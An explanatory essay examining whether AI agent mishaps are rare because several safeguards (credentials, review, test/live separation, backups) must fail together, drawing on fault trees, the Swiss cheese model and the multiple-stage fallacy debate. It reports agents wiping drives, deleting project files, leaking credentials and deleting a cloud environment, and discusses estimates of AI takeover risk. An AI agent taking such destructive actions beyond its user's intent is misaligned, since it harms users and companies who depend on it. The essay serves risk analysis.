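# Judging the argument that AI agents rarely cause harm because many things must go wrong at once

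## The argument that many things must go wrong at once

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands), a browser or a mailbox. Agents that write and run software now have millions of users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of such agents misusing their access to files. Some agents wiped whole drives, and others destroyed personal documents or leaked credentials to attackers. These events are mishaps, meaning that the agent's own action causes harm its user did not ask for.

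People often argue that a serious mishap is very unlikely because several things must go wrong at once, and each of them is fairly unlikely. This is called the conjunctive argument, and whether it holds in a given case depends a good deal on how agents run.

### How an agent acts, and what can stop it

A language model only produces text. To delete a file, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. The software around the model, called the harness, applies permissions and runs the call. The harness then returns the result, the model writes another call, and this loop can repeat hundreds of times in one session. On a developer's own computer, the commands run with the developer's privileges, so by default the agent can delete whatever the developer can.

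The harness controls an agent's permissions. Anthropic states in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that written instructions affect what the model tries to do, but only the harness's rules affect what it can do. The most familiar safeguard is the permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before it runs. In Claude Code's manual mode, the prompt shows the command, and the user can answer yes, no, or "yes, and don't ask again" for commands of that form. For a shell command, the last answer saves an allow-rule, a setting that lets a class of actions run without a prompt. The rule normally applies to every later session in the same code repository.

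In bypass mode, Claude Code acts without permission prompts, except for a few commands, such as one that would erase the home directory. Anthropic requires users to enable the mode at launch and, the first time, to accept responsibility for what the agent does unchecked. The nearest equivalent in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is "full access", which OpenAI defines as no approval prompts and no sandbox.

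A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what an agent's commands can reach. OpenAI describes the sandbox and the approval policy as layers that work together, with the first determining what Codex can technically do and the second determining when it must ask. The two protect against different errors. Anthropic warns that a shell command the user has approved can write anywhere the user's account can. With a sandbox, the operating system enforces a narrower limit. Files inside the sandbox are still exposed, however, and Zhong and colleagues found agents that deleted project files from within one.

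A model, rather than a person, can now review an agent's actions. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in "auto mode", where a second model, the classifier, reviews riskier actions before they run. By default it blocks mass deletion on cloud storage, changes to production systems, commands that tear down a company's servers and dozens of other actions. Anthropic says auto mode does not guarantee safety.

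### The argument at full strength

Suppose an agent deletes a company's live data beyond recovery. This can supposedly happen only if four conditions hold at once.

- A destructive credential lies within the agent's reach, such as a key that lets its holder delete the database. Without the key, the database refuses the command.
- The action gets no effective review. If it did, a person or a classifier would stop the command before it ran.
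- Nothing separates test work from the live system. With a proper separation, an agent clearing out test data can only delete test data.
- No backup survives. If one does, the company loses some hours of work and keeps its data.

The argument's strength comes from the need for all four conditions. If any one is absent, the harm does not occur, however badly the other three have gone. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, states this logic most exactly, in the context of industrial plant. Each barrier's failure is necessary for the accident but not sufficient, so any one barrier working as intended would have prevented it. If the barriers are independent and each has a small chance of failing, Hopkins writes, the chance that all fail simultaneously is "exceedingly small".

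There is a reasonable case that agents fit this description. In a well-run company, different people look after the four safeguards: a security team issues credentials, the developer or a classifier reviews actions, platform engineers keep test and live systems apart, and someone in operations looks after backups. A mistake by one need not make a mistake by another more likely. Vendors also add their own safeguards. OpenAI describes an internal set-up for Codex that requires the sandbox, sends eligible approval requests to a reviewing agent, and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar internet domain.

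Suppose each condition holds in 10% of sessions, an illustrative figure that nobody has measured. Of 10,000 sessions, 1,000 have a destructive credential within reach. Of those, 100 also lack effective review, 10 of the 100 also mix test work with the live system, and 1 of the 10 also has no surviving backup. So all four conditions hold in 1 session in 10,000.

Even when all four conditions hold, the agent still has to attempt the deletion. If it does so in 1 of every 1,000 such sessions, the probability of the mishap is 1 in 10 million per session. A developer who ran ten sessions every working day, or about 2,500 a year, would wait 4,000 years for it on average. That should reassure anyone who accepts the inputs and the method.

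### What the multiplication assumes

The method rests on a theorem and an assumption, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. The theorem is the chain rule of probability. For three conditions A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

P(B given A) is a conditional probability, the probability that B is true given that A is true. A fourth condition D adds a fourth factor, P(D given A and B and C). The chain rule holds however the conditions are related, because each factor is conditional on all the conditions before it.

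The attempt rate in the example is already a conditional probability, since it is the rate in sessions where all four conditions hold. Each of the four 10% figures, however, describes one condition across all sessions, estimated without regard to the other three. Using these figures in the chain rule requires assuming that the conditions are independent, meaning that learning that some of them hold does not change the probability of the others. Then P(B given A) equals P(B), P(C given A and B) equals P(C), and the product of the separate figures is correct.

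If the four conditions are independent, then of the 1,000 sessions (out of 10,000) in which the agent can reach a destructive credential, exactly 100 lack effective review, the same share as among the other 9,000. The share without backups also stays at 10% among the 10 sessions where the other three things have gone wrong. These are factual claims about companies and their habits, and four separate estimates of 10% provide no evidence for them.

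Given only that each of the four conditions holds in 10% of sessions, the probability of all four together could be anything from zero, if no session has all four, to 10%, if the same sessions have every one. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.01%, which is one value in that range. Dependence between the conditions can make the true figure lower. For example, a company might hand out powerful credentials precisely because its backups are excellent. A shared cause that makes several conditions more likely together raises the true figure, and a corrected calculation then has to use larger factors after the first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an event look improbable by splitting it into stages and multiplying their probabilities.

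### Reason's slices of cheese

Most talk of layered safeguards draws on a comparison made by James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *Human error*, an article for doctors, Reason (2000) compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained staff and written procedures are each a slice with holes in it. Harm usually follows only when the holes in many slices momentarily line up and a hazard passes through them all.

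This picture can easily lead to multiplying the probabilities of the separate failures, and some readers have gone at least partway. Perneger's 2005 paper *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* summarises the metaphor as holes that "open and close at random" and an accident that happens when they all align by chance. If that were the whole model, the product of the separate probabilities would be roughly the probability of an accident.

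Reason's own account gives less support to the calculation. The holes open, shut and move about, but they have causes, which Reason sorts into active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the system. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and managers, and can lie dormant for years. They provoke errors in the workplace, for instance through time pressure or understaffing, and they leave long-lasting holes in the defences, such as alarms that nobody trusts. One decision can therefore weaken several slices. Reason writes that mishaps are "far from being random" and tend to fall into recurrent patterns.

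An active failure can do the same. According to Reason, the operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant switched off successive safety systems. Anyone who had estimated each system's failure rate separately and multiplied the rates would have missed this.

Two years earlier, Reason (1998) had argued in *Achieving a safe culture* that an organisation's culture reaches every layer of defence at once. Because culture is pervasive, it is "uniquely suitable" for creating and sustaining gaps that line up across those defences. Hopkins, who defends Reason's model against its critics, makes a similar point after describing the ideal case of independent barriers. He argues that major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were not, rather than because something extremely improbable occurred, and that the organisational reasons for the missing barriers may be few.

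The Swiss cheese model supports the claim that accidents need several failures, but it does not give the joint probability of those failures, and Reason did not claim that it did. The magazine Flight Safety Australia quotes a later paper in which he says the model offers no detailed theory of how the parts of a complex system "interact and depend on each other".

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies the same thinking to AI agents. It treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes: system factors such as training and the code around the model, contextual factors such as the tools and information available, and finally an error by the agent. The contextual factors include tool access beyond what the task needs. Some of the system factors resemble Reason's latent conditions, because a single flaw in development can cause a whole class of incidents.

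### The argument in vendors' statements

Hardly anyone multiplies the probabilities for agents in print. The argument is usually implicit. Someone points out that the harm required a user to supply some condition, and the audience infers that the harm was a fluke.

The clearest example comes from Amazon. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing anonymous company sources, reported that Amazon's own AI tools had triggered at least two outages in its cloud business. According to TechTarget, one of those sources said the coding agent Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon answered that there was only one event, a brief interruption in December 2025 to a single service for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action.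 It added in a fuller statement to The Decoder that users need to configure which actions Kiro can take. Amazon had also told the Financial Times it was a "coincidence" that AI tools were involved. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but that an agent made it in this case.

Amazon may well be right that a narrower role would have prevented the interruption. If so, the misconfigured role was a necessary condition, but on the anonymous source's account, the agent's choice of plan was necessary too. Amazon's point also does not show that the combination was rare. Amazon later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests that such review had not been mandatory before. If it had not, two of the four conditions in the database example, excessive access and a gap in review, were present together.

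Anthropic's security documentation contains a milder version of this argument. It says that Claude Code "only has the permissions you grant it" and that the user is responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. This assigns responsibility without estimating how likely harm is, but readers could easily infer that harm is unlikely because the user would have to both grant permissions carelessly and approve an action carelessly. Anthropic does not encourage that inference for bypass mode, which it says gives no protection against unintended actions.

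The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected lend some support to the idea that mishaps need more than one failure. They traced causes to the model in 168 of the 290 reports, to the harness in 218 and to the user's review of actions in 105. These counts overlap and total 491, an average of about 1.7 of the three causes per report. This fits the idea that a mistake by the model usually has to get past something else before it does damage. The reports cannot show how often the failures coincide across all sessions, because nobody reports a session in which nothing went wrong. The same limit applies to the data on recovery. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks where the outcome was known, 40% involved harm that the user could not fully undo. People who lose data for good are probably more likely to write about it, so the share for all mishaps may be lower. But a 10% estimate for sessions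 in general does not provide the figure needed for the multiplication, which is the share without a working backup among sessions where the other safeguards have already failed.

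## The multiple-stage fallacy and the case for multiplying anyway

Yudkowsky set out the multiple-stage fallacy in a March 2016 Facebook post about an election forecast by Nate Silver, who ran the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, Silver had published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", on Donald Trump's chances of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Arbital's reference article on the dispute, *Multiple stage fallacy*, lists the stages as a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, a winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and an endgame. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of surviving each one. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, and Silver's forecast was 2%.

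Trump won the nomination, but that alone can't refute Silver's forecast, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky used a better test, comparing Silver's figures with prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as probabilities. By March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of passing the last two, while the markets gave Trump 74%.

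The comparison is a little unfair to Silver, because by March the traders knew how Trump had won and who was left to oppose him, while in August Silver had to average over every way Trump might have got that far. But the gap between Silver's 25% and the market's 74% is large. Replacing his last two 50% estimates with the market's figure, and keeping the first four, raises his overall estimate from 1.6% to 4.6%.

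Silver also came to think the number was wrong. According to Fortune (2016), he had moved to 12 or 13% by early January, before anyone had voted. In May he published a post-mortem, and the MetaFilter post *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes his conclusion that 2% or 5% was too low but 10% or 15% "would have been entirely appropriate". A 12% chance of nomination, spread evenly over six stages, means about a 70% chance at each. Few readers in 2015 would have objected to 50% instead of 70% at any one stage, but using 50% at all six makes the final answer between seven and eight times too small.

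Wang (2016) gave a rival explanation of what went wrong in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*. Wang agreed with Silver that the early forecast had no real statistical model behind it, and added that the data had long pointed towards Trump. If so, multiplying was only part of the problem, because Silver had started from a pundit's hunch and the six stages made it look like a calculation.

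### Yudkowsky's charges and the replies

Yudkowsky says people who commit the fallacy estimate each stage's probability without accounting for the earlier stages, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and assign middling probabilities to everything. He advises against estimating in stages at all.

Most of the useful replies come from the blogger Jeff Kaufman. He had estimated the chance that cryonics works, meaning that someone frozen at death is one day revived, by listing the things that could go wrong and giving each a probability. Yudkowsky called this estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy, and Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered the charges one at a time.

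Yudkowsky gives most weight to the problem of unconditioned probabilities. Anyone estimating a later stage has to suppose that every earlier stage has already happened. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the spring delegate count by picturing Trump as he was in August 2015, rather than as a candidate who had just won several contests. Kaufman accepts the rule and says he followed it. A footnote to the original estimate explained that each guess assumed nothing higher on the list had gone wrong. For example, the collapse of society and the bankruptcy of the cryonics company are clearly related, so the figure for bankruptcy covered only the worlds in which society survives and the company fails anyway.

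That answers the charge in Kaufman's case and also shows that "fallacy" is a misleading name for the method. Multiplying conditional probabilities is just the chain rule. In an answer on the forum LessWrong, one user jokes that the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" is the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. The user then identifies two related errors that are real: treating optional stages as required and failing to condition properly on the earlier ones.

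Knowing the rule may not be enough, though. Yudkowsky adds that people who merely imagine the earlier stages coming true update less than they would if they saw it happen. Kaufman calls this a real downside of the method and a reason to take its predictions less seriously, though he had tried to allow for it. For instance, he thought it fairly unlikely that simulating a revived person would prove too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap and powerful computers.

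The person who reposted Yudkowsky's text on a forum added an example that shows how hard this is. By Kaufman's figures, there was about a 3% chance that the freezing and the long storage would both go well. If they did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having grown into a large and successful industry, and that reason would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival. Kaufman's list had around 30 probabilities, and he would have had to look for explanations like this for each one to condition it properly.

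People can easily make the same mistake with the four conditions for an agent's mishap. Someone asked how often backups are missing once the other three safeguards have failed will naturally picture an ordinary company that has been unlucky three times, and answer 10% again. A better estimate would start from the kind of company where all three safeguards fail at once, because such a company is more likely to lack backups too.

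*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post by the user aront, mostly blames this failure to condition far enough. People judge many stages with the same few rules of thumb, such as "incentives are powerful" or "technology tends to change in jumps". When they suppose that an early stage happened against their expectations, they accept the new fact but keep the rule of thumb that misled them, which then distorts their next estimate.

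Aront also argues that people usually make these estimates in reply to someone who thinks the event is likely. Each stage that comes true is then evidence for that person's view of the world, including the parts the sceptic doesn't understand. Aront compares this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even if the reasons for the trades were unrelated.

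For a formal version, aront uses logical inductors, idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. After many statements from one simple source have proved correct, such a reasoner comes to trust the next, whatever it thought of each statement separately. This result concerns very long sequences, so it offers little guidance on how much to update after three or four stages.

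The post's only data concern a report by Joe Carlsmith on the risk that AI systems seize power from humanity. Carlsmith broke the argument into premises and gave each a conditional probability, and reviewers then gave their own. Aront converted these to log-odds, a scale that spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1, and checked how the premises correlated across reviewers. The correlations were positive more often than chance would readily explain, meaning that reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too.

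Aront warns readers to put almost no trust in this check. The correlations are not independent, so the significance test doesn't really apply, and aront had to leave out one reviewer and fit another's answers, which were organised differently, into the same stages. A more basic problem is that the check measures disagreement between people. It shows that some reviewers worry more than others at every stage, which could be true even if they had all conditioned perfectly.

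The pattern does matter to anyone who pools the answers. Suppose one reviewer gives 90% to each of five premises and another gives 30%. Their products are 59% and 0.2%, which average about 30%. Averaging the two reviewers' answers before multiplying gives 60% for each premise and a product of 8%. A company that asked several engineers about each safeguard and multiplied the averages would make the same mistake.

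Alternative routes get less attention in this dispute. Yudkowsky has often seen people ignore them but doubts that this was critical to Silver's error. Kaufman left them out on purpose. His main path to revival was to scan the frozen brain and run it as a simulation, and he put physical revival at under 0.1% because the chemicals that protect tissue during freezing are so toxic. Aront also thinks people exaggerate the problem of ignoring alternative routes, since in most of the disputed cases the outcome more or less implies the listed stages.

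Carlsmith's answer was more guarded. He named two premises that could be false while the catastrophe still happened, and doubted that such scenarios made up more than half of the risk. If they did make up half, multiplying the premises would give only half of the total risk. Applying any of this to AI agents requires a separate check, because there may be many more ways to lose a database than to revive a frozen patient.

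Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that people avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look improbable. If an event with a true probability of 50% is divided into ten equally probable stages, each stage needs a probability of about 93%. Someone who never goes above 80% will arrive at 11% at most.

Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this fallacy. The market gave Trump a 74% chance of winning the nomination, which implied about a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning the convention. Without a market to cite, anyone who offered such figures would have been told that events people call 90% likely happen less than 90% of the time.

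Kaufman agrees that this needs deliberate care, and admits that his first attempt handled it badly. It had so many "other" categories that together they gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for unspecified reasons. A later version fixed this, though Yudkowsky still regarded it as a trick. Yudkowsky had also said that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add stages. Kaufman replied that he had wanted cryonics to work, had set a threshold before building the model, and would have signed up if the result had exceeded it. Setting a threshold in advance is a good habit for any such estimate, although it can't stop an honest person from underestimating the probability of every stage.

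Kaufman's best argument for the method comes from sales. Businesses routinely forecast how many people will buy something by estimating the share who get through each step of a "conversion funnel". Kaufman says these forecasts do pretty well, and much better than guessing the overall rate. He gives no figures, but it is easy to see why they would. If 1,000 of 10,000 visitors to a shop's website put something in the basket, 400 of those start to pay, and 300 of those finish, the rates are 10%, 40% and 75%. Their product is 3%, which is the share of visitors who bought something.

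In a funnel, each rate is conditional by construction, because the shop counts only the people who reached that step. Nobody has to imagine being surprised by the earlier steps in order to estimate the next one. If 99% of people who enter an address go on to pay, the shop records 99%, even if a forecaster might have hesitated to guess so high. Silver had no such data for Trump, and Kaufman had none for cryonics.

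Someone who operates AI agents could measure these rates, at least for the early steps. A company can count the sessions in which an agent had access to a credential that allowed destructive actions, and then count how many of those ran without review. The last steps are harder to measure because few sessions reach them, so the company has to rely on judgment. The funnel is therefore good evidence for multiplying measured conditional rates, but much weaker evidence for multiplying four guesses of 10%.

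Yudkowsky and Kaufman disagree less than the word "fallacy" suggests. Both accept the chain rule and agree that people misuse it. Yudkowsky thinks the misuse is so hard to avoid that nobody should multiply through the stages, while Kaufman thinks that working through them is still better than making a single guess about something large and uncertain.

### The same dispute over AI takeover

Carlsmith defended his method by arguing that the alternative also has a drawback, since it is easy to miss how many things a claim requires if nobody breaks it into parts. In response to the criticism, he added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises, and also as a set of conditions for avoiding catastrophe. He also said that he had little confidence in the exact numbers. His low-to-high range for the final probability ran from 0.1% to 40%, which reflects his uncertainty but is too wide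 for the single estimate he got by multiplying to settle much.

A later exchange shows the two sides closer up. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superhuman AI with current methods would kill everyone. The review puts the chance of that kind of catastrophe at 2.6%, from five ways in which humanity might escape:

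- We never build superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training gives AI acceptable aims by default (70%).
- If it doesn't, better methods for aligning AI succeed (70%).
- If those fail too, a near miss frightens people into shutting the AI down (60%).
- If nothing else works, the AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

Catastrophe needs all five escapes to fail, so the calculation is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, which is 0.026.

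The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had not committed it, because each figure was conditional on the earlier escapes having failed. He argued that Silver's case was different because Trump would very likely pass all the stages if he passed the first three. The blogger also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake and accept long arguments without multiplying the chances that each step is right.

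Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, grants that reasoning in stages is sometimes good and that the review avoids the most obvious errors, but argues that saying "this is conditional" doesn't make it so. Harms also objects to a passage in which the blogger takes "the outside view on each step" and finds considerable uncertainty at each. An outside view here means a general sense of how such things usually go, without the details of the case. Harms thinks this is how forecasters end up with middling numbers. A forecaster who has chosen to imagine a specific chain of events can't switch to a general impression partway through.

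To show how arbitrary the results can be, Harms runs the same procedure in the other direction. For humanity to survive superintelligent AI for a century, it must survive the first year, then the second given the first, and so on. A forecaster who knows little about the year 2093 might think a 99% chance of surviving it is reasonable. But multiplying a hundred such figures together gives 0.37, so a forecaster who uses 99% for every year is predicting a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century.

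The arithmetic is correct in both directions. Which outcome looks improbable depends on which one the forecaster wrote as a chain of steps, and on whether they thought about each step or just picked a number that sounded reasonable. For example, an operator of AI agents might feel safe with a 99.9% chance that a session passes without a mishap. If sessions are independent, the chance of getting through 2,500 of them in a year without a mishap is 8%.

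Harms also lists routes that the five escapes don't cover. People could use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, a risk the blogger counts separately and puts at 8%. A single rogue system could hold humanity hostage even if most others behave well. Humanity could also lose control gradually, through competition, without a takeover. Harms adds that a list of escapes deserves the same suspicion as a list of requirements, because nobody can be sure it is complete.

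The escape through better alignment methods looks like the weakest step in the argument. The blogger gives it a 70% chance, the same as the escape by default, which has already failed by this point. But if ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than he expected, which should also lower the odds for the next method. On the other hand, people would presumably work harder on the problem once they saw the failure. The 70% may already account for both effects, but a reader can't tell from the number alone.

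Small revisions of this kind can have a large combined effect. Changing the five factors from 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.95, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 raises the product from 2.6% to 13%. Reasonable people could hold either set of estimates, so a product of five judgments can't be more precise than this. The blogger doesn't treat his estimate as a reason to relax, and he calls a risk of one in forty insane.

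### What experiments say about human estimates

Psychologists' studies of how people judge combined events seem, at first sight, to favour multiplying. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on an event made up of a series of such events. People's judgments of the combined event stayed too close to the probability of its components, so they overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

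Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe an experiment of this kind with three bets:

- Draw a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red. The chance is 50%.
- Draw red seven times running from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time. The chance is 48%.
- Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red. The chance is 52%.

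Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven, choosing the less likely bet both times. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to anchoring: people start from the number in front of them, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust far enough. Because the three chances are so close together, we can infer the direction of the error from these choices, but very little about its size.

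Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people are too optimistic about plans, which succeed only if every step goes right, and underrate the danger in complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which can fail if any one of many essential components fails. Both errors apply to AI agents. People are likely to overrate the chance of a mishap that requires four safeguards to fail together, which is like drawing seven reds in a row. But a year of sessions gives mishaps many chances to happen, by any of several routes, and people are likely to underrate the chance of at least one, just as they do with drawing at least one red in seven tries.

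In Tversky and Kahneman's later paper, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), 142 students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had been deeply concerned with social justice as a student. They were then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. Training in statistics reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. When people rated the probability of the two statements on a nine-point scale, 82% of undergraduates made the error, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

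Professional forecasters make this mistake too. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The added requirement made the event seem more than three times as likely, because the invasion helped participants imagine how the suspension might happen.

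People who distrust vivid accounts of AI disasters can fairly cite this result. An account in which an agent finds a forgotten key, misreads an error message and wipes the company's data may sound more likely than the simple statement that an agent will wipe the data. Listing the conditions and multiplying their probabilities is a sensible way to correct for that.

But in another experiment in the same paper, 58% of 115 students thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with the age of an unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29%. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that the link between age and heart attacks produces much of the error.

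But older men do have more heart attacks, so the chance that a man is both older and has had a heart attack is higher than the product of the two separate chances. The students were responding to this real link, but they put the combined chance higher than logic allows. A forecaster who multiplies the separate chances ignores the link and puts the combined chance too low.

Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, note that the rate of the conjunction fallacy reaches 80% or more for some events and is very low for others. So the Linda result doesn't justify lowering everyone's estimates by a standard amount.

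Familiarity with the separate events does not reliably correct this error either. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, gave people more experience with the separate events and found that their estimates for the combination tracked the true values more closely but were still too high on the whole. An engineer who knows how often reviews fail and how often backups fail may still misjudge how often both fail together.

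In all of these studies, people worked from a ready-made list of events. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested what happens when the list changes. They showed people a fault tree, a branching diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, and asked what share of failures belonged to each branch. With the full diagram, people put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". A second group saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. If they had noticed the gap, they should have added the missing branches' shares to "all other problems", for a total of 46.8%, but they put only 14% there. Car mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

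In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, a general account of this kind of finding. Under this theory, people judge descriptions of events, and they usually give a description a higher probability when it spells out the event's parts. In one study, students estimated that natural causes account for 58% of deaths. When other students estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%.

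Support theory helps to explain why a list of conditions can persuade. If a mishap requires several conditions, the failure of any one is a way for the session to end without harm, so listing them should make a harmless outcome seem more likely. Listing the ways an agent might destroy data should have the opposite effect. Kaufman revised his cryonics estimate, but he reports that Yudkowsky still thought it used "unpacking", itemising the failures while leaving success as a single item.

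Researchers have also tested whether breaking a problem into parts makes estimates more accurate. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reported in 1994 on 280 people who estimated unfamiliar quantities, either directly or by estimating components and multiplying them. Breaking the problem up helped when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but otherwise it often made the estimates worse. The chance of a serious agent mishap is both extreme and uncertain, which is encouraging for the method. But the study used quantities with known answers, and the correct value of each component didn't depend on what people had guessed for the others. When safeguards tend to fail together, the right probability for each failure depends on whether the others have failed.

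Both sides can therefore cite the psychology accurately. People who judge a whole scenario intuitively tend to rate it too likely, and multiplying would lower their estimates. But the experiments often supply the component probabilities, and in the marble bets the draws are independent because the marble goes back in the bag. In the cases Yudkowsky criticizes, the forecaster makes up both the stages and their probabilities, and errors in either can make the product far too low even when the multiplication is correct.

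A large collection of estimates built this way and checked against what happened would settle the matter. Aront believes that the method gives systematically low answers and has seen several people say that the record proves it, but has found no good evidence that it does. In 2016, Kaufman noted that Yudkowsky had offered two examples, Silver's forecast and the cryonics estimate, and asked readers for more. Nobody will know how the cryonics estimate turns out for a long time.

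## Checking that each condition is required

Each condition on the list makes the product of the probabilities smaller, so including one that harm doesn't require makes the estimate too low. Checking the list before assigning probabilities helps avoid this error. Engineers do this with fault trees, which start from an unwanted event and trace it back to its causes. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) tells analysts to define the purpose, the unwanted event and the scope before drawing the tree. It then advises them to "think small" by naming only the immediate events that are necessary and sufficient for the unwanted event, and then doing the same for each of those.

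### The harm and the unit

For a launcher with a crew, NASA's analysts might study the loss of the vehicle, the crew or the mission, and each choice gives a different tree. The harm in the four-condition example from the first section is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the agent deletes live data beyond recovery, which requires that no backup survives, or only that the agent deletes live data, which is still a harm to a company that spends a weekend restoring its database. Multiplying all four probabilities to estimate the second harm wrongly includes the 10% chance that no backup survives, which makes the estimate ten times too small.

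The scope also determines what the analyst takes as given, which for an agent means the harness version, the permission mode and the credentials on the machine. If the estimate covers only sessions in bypass mode, the absence of permission prompts has a probability of 1.

The next choice is whether to state the risk per action, per session or per year. Suppose each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a mishap, a session has 200 actions, and a developer runs 2,500 sessions a year. If the risk is constant and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one mishap is about 1 in 5,000 per session and 39% per developer per year. All three figures describe the same agent, so people can quote whichever suits their case.

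Published test results often don't show whether each condition is required. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) examined 102 safety evaluations of agents. Most give one failure rate at a fixed limit on steps or attempts, and converting that rate into a risk per attempt requires more data. None published everything needed to work out how the risk builds up from one attempt to the next.

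All the factors in a product also have to use the same unit. An attempted deletion is a single action, while a company can go without backups for months. If 10% of companies have no backups, the chance of a missing backup is 100% in every session at those companies and zero at the others. The 10% is a fair average across companies, but a company that has never tested its backups shouldn't apply it to itself.

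### Required, typical and default conditions

The test for a required condition is to suppose that it is false and look for a way the harm could still happen. For any condition C:

P(harm) = P(C) × P(harm given C) + P(not C) × P(harm given not C)

If C is required, the second term is zero. The conjunctive argument always leaves that term out, which is correct only for required conditions.

Many mishaps probably happen when a user approves a destructive command without reading it, but this condition is typical rather than required. With a broad allow-rule or in bypass mode, the command runs without anyone approving it. Suppose careless approval occurs in 10% of sessions, and harm follows in 1 in 1,000 of those sessions and 1 in 10,000 of the rest. Sessions with careless approval then add 1 in 10,000 to the overall risk per session, and the rest add 0.9 in 10,000. An estimate that counts only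 sessions with careless approval therefore leaves out almost half of the risk.

Broader wording can fix this. "Nobody effectively reviews the command" covers careless approval, allow-rules and bypass mode, and it comes much closer to being required. But it is also true more often than any one of the three, so it needs a higher probability. An estimate goes wrong if it uses the broad wording to argue that the condition is required but keeps the probability of the narrow one.

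Yudkowsky points to the sixth stage of Silver's forecast, an endgame at the party convention. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that no convention fight took place. Without a separate 50% factor for the sixth stage, Silver's method gives 3.1% instead of 1.6%.

Other conditions are required but already hold by default. An agent can't delete a developer's files without permission to do so, but on the developer's own computer it normally has that permission from the start, so the probability of this condition should be close to 1. Setting it at 30% because it sounds like one more thing that must go wrong makes the mishap look about a third as likely as it is.

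### Other routes to the same harm

A list of conditions describes one route to the harm. Fault-tree analysts call the smallest set of events that is enough to cause the harm a minimal cut set, and most systems have several. Weglian (2026), in *Cut Set Analysis*, a tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute, works through an example with six events and five routes:

- A alone
- B and E
- C, D and E
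- C, D and F
- B, C and F

The tutorial's totals are consistent with a 1% chance for each event. The harm then has a probability of 1.01%, nearly all of it from A. Someone who knew only the route through C, D and F would multiply three 1% chances and get one in a million, about 10,000 times too low.

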